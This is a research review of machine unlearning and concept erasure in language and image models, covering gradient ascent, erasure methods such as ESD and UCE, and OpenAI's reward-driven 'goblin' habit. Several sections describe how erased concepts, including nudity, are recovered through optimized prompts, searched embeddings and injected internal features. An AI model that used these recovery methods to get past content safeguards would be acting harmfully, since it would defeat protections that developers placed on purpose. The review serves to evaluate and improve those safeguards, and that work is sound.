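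Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, show why such overlap is a problem of principle for gradient ascent. If the forget set is a random sample of *n* training examples, a model retrained without them should be about as accurate on them as on any new data:

P(the two accuracies differ by ε or more) ≤ 2 × e^(−2*n*ε²)

With 1,000 examples, the chance that the retrained model's accuracy on forgotten and new images differs by five percentage points or more is at most 2 × e^(−5), or 1.3%. If it would label 90% of new images correctly, it would almost certainly label between 85% and 95% of the forgotten ones correctly. A method that lowers accuracy on the forgotten images to 20% has damaged the model without reproducing the effect of retraining.

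Random forget sets are an extreme case, but correlation between the forget and retain sets can be enough. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues proved that, for logistic regression, combining gradient ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set can move the weights directly away from the retrained solution, which is worse than doing nothing. Their experiments used only image classifiers and logistic regression, but the same problem probably affects common facts in language models, since many passages outside any forget set also imply that Paris is the capital of France.

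Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, try to predict difficulty from inside the model. For each example they identify a circuit, the set of connections between the network's components that contribute most to its answer. They compare this circuit with one taken from examples that were easy to unlearn and one from examples that were hard:

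difficulty = (1 − similarity to easy) ÷ [(1 − similarity to easy) + (1 − similarity to hard)]

An example with a similarity of 0.8 to the easy circuit and 0.4 to the hard one scores 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25, so it should be fairly easy to unlearn. Hard examples tended to depend on longer routes through later layers.

Cheng and colleagues tested the score on TOFU, a standard collection of questions about invented authors. Averaged over four methods, an index of unlearning success was 57.8 for the usual forget set, 61.1 for a set scored as easy to unlearn and 43.7 for one scored as hard. TOFU has 20 questions about every author, so differences in frequency are unlikely to explain this gap. However, the score is partly circular because the hard and easy circuits it relies on came from trial unlearning. The results show that examples resembling those that were hard to unlearn also tend to be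 hard to unlearn, but they don't explain why the original examples were hard.

### Unlearning in the Hubble models

The Hubble models were trained with texts inserted a randomly assigned number of times, so they can be used to test unlearning on knowledge from pretraining. Wei and colleagues used the model with 8 billion weights and 500 billion training tokens, and tried to remove half of the book passages and invented biographies that appeared 256 times in its training data. They used the other half to check whether the unlearning spared similar material, and the matching model trained without insertions to show what successful removal should look like.

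The experiments tested three unlearning methods at many settings. RMU pushes the model's internal activations on the forget set towards a random direction and keeps them close to their original values on other text. Representation rerouting also changes internal activations, while SatImp weights tokens differently in the forget loss. The retain set was ordinary Wikipedia text.

No method made the model forget the chosen items without also losing some of the similar items it was supposed to keep, though SatImp came closest. Using the items to be kept as the retain set didn't help much, and the other two methods did worse with it.

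All the targets had 256 copies, so these tests can't show whether text repeated 256 times is harder to remove than text repeated 16 times. Wei and colleagues, citing Krishnan and colleagues, fixed the number so that differences in frequency would not distort the comparison of methods. Removing the targets also damaged other biographies, even though the people were invented and unrelated, and the biographies had little in common except their template. Apparently a shared format is enough for the removal of one memory to harm another.

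### Frequency or entanglement

Researchers call knowledge entangled when a model represents it with much the same internal structure as other knowledge. Frequent facts are probably more entangled than rare ones, because each additional page about Paris tends to link the city to something else. Frequency might therefore predict how hard a fact is to unlearn only because it correlates with entanglement.

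There is now good evidence that entanglement matters independently of frequency. Wybitul and colleagues trained six models with 254 million weights on the same Wikipedia text, of which about 4% was biology. They let biology articles update only a small set of weights reserved for the subject, for a share of training that varied between models. This separated the model's representation of biology from the rest without changing how often any fact appeared. They then unlearned biology and compared the models at an equal level of forgetting. With two of three methods, damage to other knowledge was about four times lower in the most separated models than in the most entangled one. With the third, it was 1.3 times lower, a difference within the margin of error. The training method also concentrates biology in a few weights, so part of the benefit might come from where biology is stored rather than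 from reduced entanglement.

Wu and colleagues found a similar effect in the training text. When a paragraph mixed facts to forget with facts to keep about the same person, most selectivity scores were near 0.5, so the model lost both kinds at about the same rate. Listing the same facts in separate sentences raised the scores by 0.09 to 0.14. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) likewise report that the relation between the forget set and other data predicts collateral damage better than other features of the data.

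Entanglement can't easily explain the biography experiment, though. Krishnan and colleagues assigned universities and employers at random, so people in the frequent group had no more connections than people in the rare group. Everyone had the same kinds of facts, and only the number and wording of the biographies differed. The 20-point gap is therefore the best evidence that exposure has an effect of its own, at least in very small models. Either explanation could account for the OLMo results on capitals and authors. Either could also explain why, in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), models that handle both text and images lost fine-tuned knowledge much faster under unlearning than knowledge from pretraining, which is usually more repeated and more connected.

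To separate the effects of exposure and entanglement, researchers could add invented people to the pretraining data and randomly assign how many passages describe each person, whether the passages vary in wording, and how many other facts depend on that person. They would then unlearn each group separately, in sets of equal size, and compare the groups at the same level of damage to other knowledge. People with many passages but no connections should be hard to remove if exposure is the cause, and people with few passages but many connections should be hard to remove if entanglement is. The researchers would also need to test each fact in formats that the unlearning didn't use, since the gap in the biography experiment didn't show up in question scores alone.

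Part of this could be tested without new pretraining, because Hubble already includes biographies with 16, 64 and 256 copies, and a version of the model trained on paraphrases. On the loss-based test, memorization already reaches its maximum at 64 copies. If biographies with 256 copies were harder to unlearn than those with 64, that would mean repetition still protects a fact after the usual measures of memorization have stopped rising.

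Such an experiment could also show whether distinctiveness makes facts easier to unlearn, the opposite of frequency's effect. A distinctive fact shares few features with others, so removing it should do less damage to other knowledge, even if a few cues were enough to elicit it before removal. The results on separated biology and on images with peculiar noise both suggest this, but neither study compared distinctive and ordinary facts that a language model had seen equally often.

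## What concept erasure removes from image models

In image models, researchers have used the same erasure methods on famous characters, which are distinctive, and on everyday objects, which mostly are not. The language experiments lack this comparison. Famous characters have usually been easier to erase, at least by the simplest test.

### Fine-tuning away from a concept

One family of methods trains a model to steer away from a concept whenever a caption names it. A widely used example is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), by Gandikota and colleagues. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) gives its goal as

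new P(x) ∝ old P(x) ÷ P(c | x)^η

Here *x* is a picture, P(c | x) is the probability that the picture matches concept *c*, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose a picture of Snoopy and a picture of another dog were equally likely before erasure, and their probabilities of matching "Snoopy" are 0.9 and 0.1. If η is 1, erasure makes the Snoopy picture one-ninth as likely as the other.

A diffusion model doesn't calculate these probabilities, but its predictions follow the slope of their logarithm, and logarithms turn division into subtraction. The goal therefore becomes a target for the network's prediction, which Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, write in this form:

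target = unconditional − λ × (conditional − unconditional)

Both predictions on the right come from a frozen copy of the original model, and λ is the strength. The earlier pixel had a brightness of 0.40 without the caption and 0.44 with it, so a λ of 1 gives a target of 0.36. Gradient updates then move the edited model's prediction for the caption toward this target. When a user asks for the concept, guidance at 7.5 multiplies the new difference and gives 0.40 + 7.5 × (0.36 − 0.40) = 0.10, which makes the pixel much darker instead of brighter.

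This training changes how the model responds to a caption, but does not directly train the prediction it makes without a caption, which it learned from all its pictures, including those of Snoopy. Gradient ascent on pictures of the concept is blunter because it simply makes the model worse at predicting them.

### Rewriting the link between words and pictures

The other family of erasure methods edits the cross-attention layers, which connect the caption to the image. These layers multiply the embedding of each token in the caption by two matrices. One produces a key, which determines where the token affects the image, and the other produces a value, which determines what the effect is. According to *TRACE* (2025), these two matrices determine how concepts in the text influence the picture.

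To erase Snoopy, a method can change the matrices so that "Snoopy" produces the keys and values that "dog" used to produce. The substitute is called an anchor concept. The new matrix *W* should also leave other words alone, so the method minimizes

Σ |*W* × erased word − old *W* × its anchor|² + Σ |*W* × kept word − old *W* × kept word|²

The first sum covers the words to erase, and the second the words to keep. Researchers call this a closed-form edit because linear algebra gives the best *W* in a single calculation, without gradient updates. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), also by Gandikota and colleagues, works this way.

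A simplified example shows where side effects come from. Suppose each embedding is a single number, 2 for "Snoopy" and 1 for "dog", and the old *W* is 3. "Snoopy" then produces 6 and "dog" produces 3. The edit should make both produce 3, but no single value of *W* does that. Total squared error is smallest at *W* = 1.8, where "Snoopy" produces 3.6 and "dog" drops to 1.8. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so an edit can usually treat two words separately, but words with similar embeddings still interfere.

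The result also depends on the anchor. Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, used "Paris" as the anchor when they erased the Eiffel Tower with UCE, and the model drew Paris streets. With "impressionism" as the anchor for Monet's style, the pictures looked much as before. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found that a fixed generic anchor unnecessarily damages other concepts, and that choosing an anchor for each erased concept preserves them better.

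### Snoopy, bananas and cats

Fuchi and Takagi's method applies gradient ascent to the text encoder and leaves the image network unchanged. It uses four photographs of the concept and takes seven or eight seconds. Each epoch, or pass through the photographs, consists of two updates. The Eiffel Tower had mostly disappeared from generated images after the second epoch, and Snoopy also disappeared early, but the banana didn't disappear until the end of the fifth.

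Fuchi and Takagi suggest that common nouns like "banana" occur more often in the training data than proper nouns, so the model's knowledge of them is more deeply rooted. However, they did not count occurrences, and they compared only three concepts, which they judged by eye.

Fuchi and Takagi (2025) ran a larger test in *Erasing with Precision*, with 11 erasure methods and 18 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. In the first part, the prompts named the concept. A picture scored zero if two other models both found the concept in it. Otherwise, its score was the similarity, usually about 0.95, between a description of it and one of the original model's picture. The average score is therefore roughly the share of pictures without the concept. In the second part, the prompts described or implied the concept without naming it, and the score was based on comparing the pictures themselves.

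The table counts the methods, out of 11, that scored above 0.9 in the first part and below 0.1 in the second.

| Concept | Erased when named | Nearly always returned when not named |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 5 |
| Dog | 2 | 9 |
| Frog | 4 | 4 |
| Tench (a fish) | 11 | 0 |
| Gas pump | 11 | 0 |
| Golf ball | 11 | 0 |
| Van Gogh's style | 11 | 9 |
| Monet's style | 8 | 7 |
| Pikachu | 11 | 2 |
| Homer Simpson | 11 | 0 |
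| Donald Trump | 11 | 3 |

Only two methods, SDD and Receler, erased all three of the difficult animals, and SDD also ruined the model's other pictures. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023) designed Receler to withstand reworded prompts. It adds a small trainable component to the model and trains that component against prompts that bring the concept back.

### Frequency, breadth or a single name

Grammar can't explain the pattern, since "tench", "gas pump" and "golf ball" are common nouns too. Frequency fits better. Cats and dogs are far more common on the web than tench, and frogs, which are probably in between, had an average score in between. But every method removed Donald Trump when the prompt used his name, even though he must appear in far more captions than tench, and perhaps in more than frogs.

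Another possible explanation is breadth of meaning. Cats come in many breeds and poses, while most golf balls look alike. Fuchi and Takagi gave this explanation in 2024 when their method failed to erase "church", which they suggested covers a large region of the text encoder's space. But their method also failed on "parachute", which doesn't seem especially broad or common.

A third possibility is that a concept is easy to erase when the model depends on a single name for it. When He and colleagues misspelled characters' names by one letter, most of the characters no longer appeared, which suggests that the link between a name and a character can depend on the exact spelling. An edit that redirects the name could break that link. But a cat can also be called a kitten or a tabby, and it may appear in a picture of a cosy living room whose caption mentions no animal. After an erasure method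 called SPM was applied, the model drew no cats when the prompt said "cat" but drew one every time the prompt only implied it, so SPM had apparently blocked little more than the word.

The same explanation applies to Van Gogh. All 11 methods stopped the model from imitating him on request, but with nine of them his style returned almost every time when the prompt did not name it. After erasure with SPM, the prompt "a painting of starry night" was enough to bring it back. Like the indirect anchors for Mario, those words are strongly linked to one artist. Fuchi and Takagi found characters and celebrities less vulnerable, perhaps because Stable Diffusion 1.4 seldom draws a particular politician or cartoon father from a description, even before erasure.

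Distinctiveness therefore seems to make a concept easier to suppress, because a method has to cover only a narrow range of names and appearances. Frequency probably makes a concept harder to suppress, but these tests can't separate its effect from that of breadth, since cats are both frequent and varied. A cleaner experiment would teach a model invented objects, using the same number of pictures for each but varying how many names it has and how much its appearance changes. Varying the number of pictures separately would show the effect of frequency.

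### Whether an erased concept is gone

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways erasure could work. In avoidance, the model retains the concept but generates something else when a caption names it. In destruction, the model becomes unlikely to produce the concept by any means. They erased ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods and then tried to bring the concepts back.

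One of their tests was the search for unusual inputs, and another used the partly finished images mentioned earlier, for which the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps. The table shows how often a classifier found the erased concept and how accurately it identified unrelated concepts the model was supposed to keep.

| Method | Concept named | Input found by search | Partly finished image | Unrelated concepts |
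|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD, other layers | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All seven methods looked successful when the prompt named the concept, but they differed on the other tests. UCE and the cross-attention version of ESD mostly produced avoidance, while gradient ascent came closest to destruction. However, after gradient ascent the classifier recognized unrelated concepts only about half the time. As with language models, methods that remove more of the target also tend to damage more of everything else.

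These tests can themselves supply information about the erased concept. A search for inputs that produce pictures of dogs can give the model part of what a dog looks like, and an image from the original model may already contain a rough dog after ten steps. A third test avoids this by adding extra random noise, which contains no information about dogs, after every step. The concept appeared in 30.7% of results for the cross-attention version of ESD and 21.9% for UCE, compared with 2.7% for gradient ascent and 1.1% for STEREO. Lu and colleagues kept the best of several attempts, which raises these figures, but a model that retained no information about the concept should rarely produce it even over many attempts.

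Lu and colleagues also looked at what the models generated in place of the erased concept. After gradient ascent or the task-vector method, which subtracts the weight changes that would strengthen the concept, the images often showed the same replacement. After ESD, the replacements were more varied. This fits the distinction between removing a concept and avoiding it, because a model that is still guided toward a dog but can no longer generate one should produce something close to a dog, while a model that is no longer guided by the caption could produce almost anything. They note that avoidance can also produce consistent replacements, so this evidence is weaker than the rest.

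### An audit of internal features

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small change to a model's internal activity could restore an erased concept. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. They trained the autoencoders only on the original model, using pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "cat" and "dog" in the same scene. This showed which features responded to the concept and which of those responses weakened after erasure.

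Each test added the original model's response on 30 weakened features to the edited model while it generated new scenes, with the weights and prompts unchanged. The control added the same values to randomly chosen features. A concept counted as recovered if a detector found it significantly more often than in the control, and by at least 20 percentage points.

The audit applied six erasure methods to 13 concepts, again in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the 78 combinations, 67 produced enough successfully erased pictures to test. One of these was ESD applied to cats, which had failed in *Erasing with Precision*. Difficulty therefore depends on a method's settings as well as on the concept.

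The erased concept returned in 26 of 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, but in only 14 of 39 involving art styles, characters or logos. Bicycles returned in every picture for four of the methods, while Pikachu returned in at most 25% of pictures and Monet's style never did. This resembles the contrast between cats and Pikachu in the simpler test, and suggests that erasure removed more than the link between the distinctive concepts and their names.

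That conclusion depends on the kind of change the researchers tried. Adding the average difference in activity across all features, instead of 30, brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner in some cases. A style may involve many features at once, so a method that restores only a few could miss it.

The recovery rates for objects are also less reliable than they appear. Shi and colleagues tried two rules for choosing where to intervene and counted a combination as recovered if either worked. One rule recovered 22 combinations, the other recovered 37, and together they recovered 40. Shi and colleagues also based some of their choices on the test results. For cats erased with UCE, the detector found a cat in 76% of the pictures in the main experiment. When they fixed the settings beforehand and generated new pictures, it found a cat in only 7 of 48, and in none from the control.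 Human judges were more favourable, accepting 10 of 20 pictures from the intervention and 1 of 20 from the control as a recognizable cat in the requested scene. With FLUX.1-schnell, a newer generator, a dog breed returned in 11 of 48 pictures, barely more than the control's 8.

The detector could also respond to fragments, such as fur without a cat. The audit has the same weakness as the test that copied features into image classifiers. The added activity came from the original model, so the edited model may not be able to produce it by itself. That activity could make the concept appear even when the prompt described something else.

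### Erasure after ordinary fine-tuning

Users of open models often train them further to draw their own pet or favourite style. Li and colleagues tested seven erasure methods to see whether such training brings back an erased concept that the new pictures don't contain. They erased "gun" from Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned the edited model on four pictures of a dog, and measured how often guns reappeared.

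ESD changed the most. Its failure rate rose from 2% to 24% after fine-tuning with DreamBooth, a common way of teaching a model a new subject, and to 6% and 10% with two other fine-tuning methods. UCE's rate rose only from 8% to 10% with DreamBooth. Most of these scores differ by multiples of two points, which suggests about 50 test prompts, so a small rise may come from one or two pictures.

Prompts that a program had optimized to defeat the erasure gave mixed results. On one test, ESD's failure rate rose from 20% to 51% after DreamBooth fine-tuning, but on another it fell from 47% to 24%. Ordinary fine-tuning can undo part of an erasure, but it doesn't reliably bring the concept back.

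Li and colleagues propose that erasure fades when it alters parts of the network that fine-tuning tends to restore. They studied attention heads, small units that pass information between parts of the image or between the caption and the image. When they fine-tuned the original model in several ways, the output of some heads hardly changed. When they fine-tuned erased models, the same heads ended up closest to their original output. Their method, SHACE, leaves the 30 most stable heads untouched and erases the concept by changing the remaining weights. After DreamBooth fine-tuning, its failure rate rose from 0% to 6%, compared with a rise from 0% to 34% when no heads were protected.

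The elasticity hypothesis would predict a return to the original output, but a control experiment weakens the case for stable heads. With 30 random heads protected instead, the failure rate rose from 2% to 4% after fine-tuning, and with the 30 least stable heads protected, it rose from 0% to 4%. Protecting the stable heads did make the erasure stronger against optimized prompts, with a failure rate of 16% after DreamBooth fine-tuning, compared with 42% for random heads. Most of that advantage existed before fine-tuning, when the rates were 10% and 34%. Restricting where the erasure can make changes seems to help it last, while the choice of heads mainly affects how thorough it is at the start.

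Training the model on dog pictures is a milder test than training it on pictures of the erased concept itself. Li and colleagues say that neither SHACE nor similar methods can guarantee that a concept stays erased after the latter.

### Where a memorized image is stored

Removing one memorized photograph differs from removing a concept because the model should still be able to draw similar things. Researchers disagree about whether a single picture occupies only a small part of the network, which might make it easier to remove than a concept.

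In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) searched for the neurons responsible for memorization in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their method, NeMo, relies on a memorized caption leading to almost the same first prediction from any starting noise. It finds neurons in the cross-attention value layers that are unusually active for the caption and switches them off until the predictions vary normally. It then switches them back on one at a time and selects only those that restore the copying.

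NeMo identified a median of four neurons for captions that produced exact copies, and only one for 28 captions. Two neurons, one associated with people and the other with podcast covers, were responsible for 17% of the exactly copied pictures. Switching off the identified neurons cut the typical similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off random neurons left it at 0.80. The quality of other pictures hardly changed.

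In *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace*, Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) searched for weights associated with memorization in the feed-forward layers, which process each part of the image separately. They scored every weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signal it receives, then selected high-scoring weights that mattered more for memorized captions than for an empty prompt. The selected weights were largely the same across ten different groups of ten captions and made up less than 1% of the weights in those layers. Setting the weights from one group to zero also reduced copying for captions outside the group.

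The pruning method was also tested on newly memorized pictures, using a model fine-tuned on a data set in which 100 pictures each appeared 50 times. A standard extraction test recovered eight of those pictures before pruning and none afterward.

The two methods locate the memories in different types of layers, yet both stop the copying. This could happen if copying depends on a sequence of steps and each method disrupts a different one. Hintersdorf and colleagues similarly say that the neurons they found trigger the copying, while other parts of the network carry it out.

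*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf et al., 2026), co-written by two of the lead researchers behind NeMo, showed that memorized images remained in the model after pruning. The team searched for text embeddings that would make a pruned model reproduce a given training image. The table shows the share of exactly memorized images that the model copied at least once in ten attempts.

| Model | Original caption | Embedding found by search |
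|---|---|---|
| After pruning with NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| After pruning with Chavhan and colleagues' method | 0% | 72% |

A long enough search can make a model reproduce almost any picture, so the same limited search was also run on pictures the model had not memorized. It reproduced almost none of them, and they took at least ten times as many steps as the memorized ones. The pruned models had therefore kept the memorized images and lost only the ability to produce them from their captions.

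A search from 100 random starting points found 100 embeddings that all produced the same image and were even more spread out than the starting points. This is consistent with a memorized image being an attraction basin that can be reached from many starting points. Activity inside the network varied about as much across these embeddings as it did across captions of different images. When applied to these embeddings, the two pruning methods often selected different weights for the same image.

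Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorization is not local. Their evidence against the two pruning methods is strong, but the general claim goes somewhat beyond it. They compared the network's activity only at the first step of generation, so the different routes to a memorized image might still converge on a shared set of weights later. When they pruned 10% of the feed-forward weights instead of 1%, the memorized images disappeared, but the model's other pictures got much worse. If a small set of weights does store the memorized images, nobody has yet found a way to remove it without damaging the rest of the model's output.

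Their alternative changes the whole model. It repeatedly searches for embeddings that trigger a memorized image, then trains the model to produce similar pictures from them instead of copies. Training on ordinary pictures as well preserves the model's other abilities. After five epochs, the search could recover only 2% of the images, and a standard measure of image quality had slightly improved. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, the search could recover 6%. Fine-tuning only a small set of added weights did not work.

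Concept erasure with ESD was not an adequate substitute, since the search still recovered 98% of the images afterward. This is presumably because ESD trains against one caption and its variants, while the image has many other triggers. The new method was tested with the same kind of search used in its training, so a different search might find triggers that this one misses. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the one image that survived the new method had a very large number of copies in the training data.

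## Unwanted habits and dispositions

Researchers can count the copies of a fact, book or photograph in the training data and compare a model's output with the original. They can't do this for a verbal habit or a tendency to deceive, because neither has such an original. In the best-documented case, a habit of mentioning goblins, the cause investigators found was in post-training, not pretraining.

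### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures frequently in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become too familiar, and OpenAI investigated its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of the creatures asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time.

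The increase was much larger with GPT-5.4, and most of the goblins came from one setting. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which OpenAI implemented partly through a system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's first message. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality called for a playful, enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, goblins were therefore about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it:

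(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, a news report on the post, gives the change in goblin mentions from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 for each personality. Mentions rose by 3,881% with Nerdy, 737% with Quirky, 265% with Friendly and 64% with the default personality, and fell with Efficient and Professional. A playful prompt encourages odd metaphors, which could explain why Nerdy had the most goblins, but not why they also became more common with the default personality.

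### From reward to training data

OpenAI took answers the model had written during reinforcement learning and compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, those answers should have scored higher in about half. The post doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores, so the strength of the effect is unclear.

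The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. But as creatures became more common in samples with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. To use invented numbers, if the rate with the prompt rose from 1% to 5%, a rate of 0.01% without it would rise to about 0.05%. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so we should expect some spread, as in the priming experiments with "vermilion".

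Reusing the model's answers as training data could spread the habit further. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward favours playful answers, some of which contain a distinctive word, so the model starts to write the word more often. Developers then use some of the model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the word even more likely.

A simple calculation shows how fast such a loop could grow. Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and the selection process is twice as likely to keep an answer that does. If the next model matches the frequencies in the selected answers, then in each round

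new odds of a goblin = old odds × 2

The odds that an answer mentions a goblin start at 1 to 999. They reach 32 to 999 after five rounds, or about 3% of answers, and 1,024 to 999 after ten, or about half. Real training also uses human-written text and many other rewards, which would slow this growth. But the calculation doesn't depend on how often goblins occur in the pretraining data, as long as the model mentions one occasionally.

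When OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as habitual words, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. This shows that the habit had reached the data, as the loop predicts. The post doesn't report a comparison with a model trained without those examples, so it is unknown how much the reward and the reused answers each contributed.

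"Goblin" is an unusual word for a model to overuse, but other words have probably become common in a similar way. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) identified words that post-trained Llama used much more than the base version. In an experiment, human evaluators preferred texts that contained more of these words. The paper suggests that people who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. If so, a reward based on their choices would favour those words even if nobody wanted more of them.

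### What each remedy changed

OpenAI took four steps against the goblins, and each acted on a different part of the process.

| Remedy | What it changed | Published evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality | The prompts that the model received | Fewer creatures in GPT-5.4 |
| Removing the reward that favoured creatures | Later reinforcement learning | None |
| Filtering out training examples with creature words | Later training data | None |
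| Adding an instruction to Codex | The prompt for one product | None |

Retiring the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026 did not change GPT-5.4's weights. Mentions of creatures fell because users could no longer choose the setting that produced most of them. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Removing a prompt that brings out a habit can't undo what a model has already learned from the reward and the fine-tuning examples.

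Staff noticed the creatures as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the company added an instruction to the prompt. The instruction, which Willison (2026) quotes in full, is pure suppression in the terms used here. It forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and any other animal or creature unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. According to Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins*, the instruction was in a document that OpenAI had posted on GitHub. OpenAI later published a command that lets users remove it.

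OpenAI doesn't say in its post how well the instruction worked, and outside evidence is thin. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, an online post, reports a test of five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, with ten answers to each question. When asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times without the Codex prompt and never with it. When asked for a creature that starts with "G", GPT-5.4 never answered "goblin" without the prompt but answered it three times with the prompt. GPT-5.5, the model the instruction was written for, didn't answer "goblin" in either case. The Codex prompt also contains many other instructions, so even a clear difference could have another cause.

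The tester took the lack of goblins as evidence against reward training as the cause, but OpenAI's audit supports that explanation. One-word answers were probably the wrong place to look for a habit that showed up in metaphors. The same post quotes Arena, a service that tracks how people use and rate models. Arena had plotted creature words in its own traffic and noted that it ran GPT-5.5 without the instruction. Comparing that traffic with similar requests in Codex would be more informative than asking directly about goblins.

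OpenAI doesn't appear to have published creature counts for its GPT-6 models, so it is also unclear whether removing the reward and filtering the data ended the habit.

### Instructions not to mention something

An instruction not to mention goblins also puts the word "goblins" in the prompt. In the "white bear" experiments of the 1980s, psychologists found that asking people not to think of a white bear could make the thought harder to avoid. Language models might have a similar problem, since words in a prompt tend to make related words more likely.

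Early models often failed to follow instructions about what not to do. *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022) found that making models larger did little to help them follow instructions containing "not", while fine-tuning helped in every setting tested. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) called the task of avoiding one topic and discussing another the "Pink Elephant Problem", and noted that naming the unwanted topic made a model more likely to mention it.

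Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how often a model uses a word it was told not to use, and what predicts this. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and 2,500 prompts that each asked for a single word and had one natural answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana calculated P₀, the probability that the model would give the natural answer when it was allowed to, and then generated 16 answers to each prompt with an instruction not to use that answer.

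The model broke the ban in 5% of answers when P₀ was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. A fitted curve describes the trend:

P(forbidden word) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

This gives 5% when P₀ is 0, 17% when it is 0.5 and 45% when it is 1. Individual prompts varied widely around the curve, so P₀ predicts the average better than it predicts a particular answer.

Despite these figures, naming a word in order to forbid it helped a great deal when the model was likely to say it. Averaged over the prompts with the highest P₀, the ban lowered the word's probability by about 56 percentage points. Over those with the lowest P₀, where the word was unlikely anyway, it raised the probability by less than one point.

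Although the average change at low P₀ was small, some changes were large. In 62 of those 1,004 prompts, the forbidden word became the model's preferred answer, with its probability rising by an average of 41 points. Across all levels of P₀, the ban raised the word's probability in 27% of the prompts where the model failed and 13% of those where it complied. Part of that gap is due to the definition of failure, since a word must be probable to become the preferred answer. Most failures still happened because the ban had too little effect, not because it made the word more likely.

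Rana also looked for where in the network the ban takes effect, by copying internal activity from a run without the ban into a run with it. In the last eight of the model's 28 layers, this raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 38 points in cases where the model had complied. In cases where it had failed, copying lowered the probability by up to 15 points, so the ban itself was making the word more likely. Copying activity in the early layers made no difference.

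The test is harsher than most real instructions, because a model that can't say "Paris" has no other good one-word answer. A model told to avoid "gremlin" can still call a programmer's bug a "bug". The results also come from one small model.

A larger comparison is harder to interpret. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) told nine open models not to mention a word, added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and then measured the word's probability. They report that the ban makes the word more likely, especially when the added text is on a related subject. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no such effect.

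But their main measure compares the word's probability after a shorter text with its probability after the longest ones:

rebound = log₂ P(word after this much text) − average log₂ P(word after the longest texts)

A rebound of 1 means the word is twice as likely as after the longest texts. All the prompts being compared contain the ban, so a positive value shows that the word becomes less likely as the ban gets further back in the prompt. Any recently mentioned word might do the same. To show that the ban itself backfires, the comparison would need a prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it, and another that doesn't mention it at all.

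A model that obeys a ban on a concept still carries that concept in its internal activity. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect 17 kinds of concept in the activity of Llama 3.1 8B. They kept only answers that avoided the forbidden concept. At the last token of the text, the classifiers detected the concept more easily after a ban than after an unrelated prompt. This difference was largest in the third layer and then shrank, whereas the concept stayed detectable across the layers when the prompt openly asked about it.

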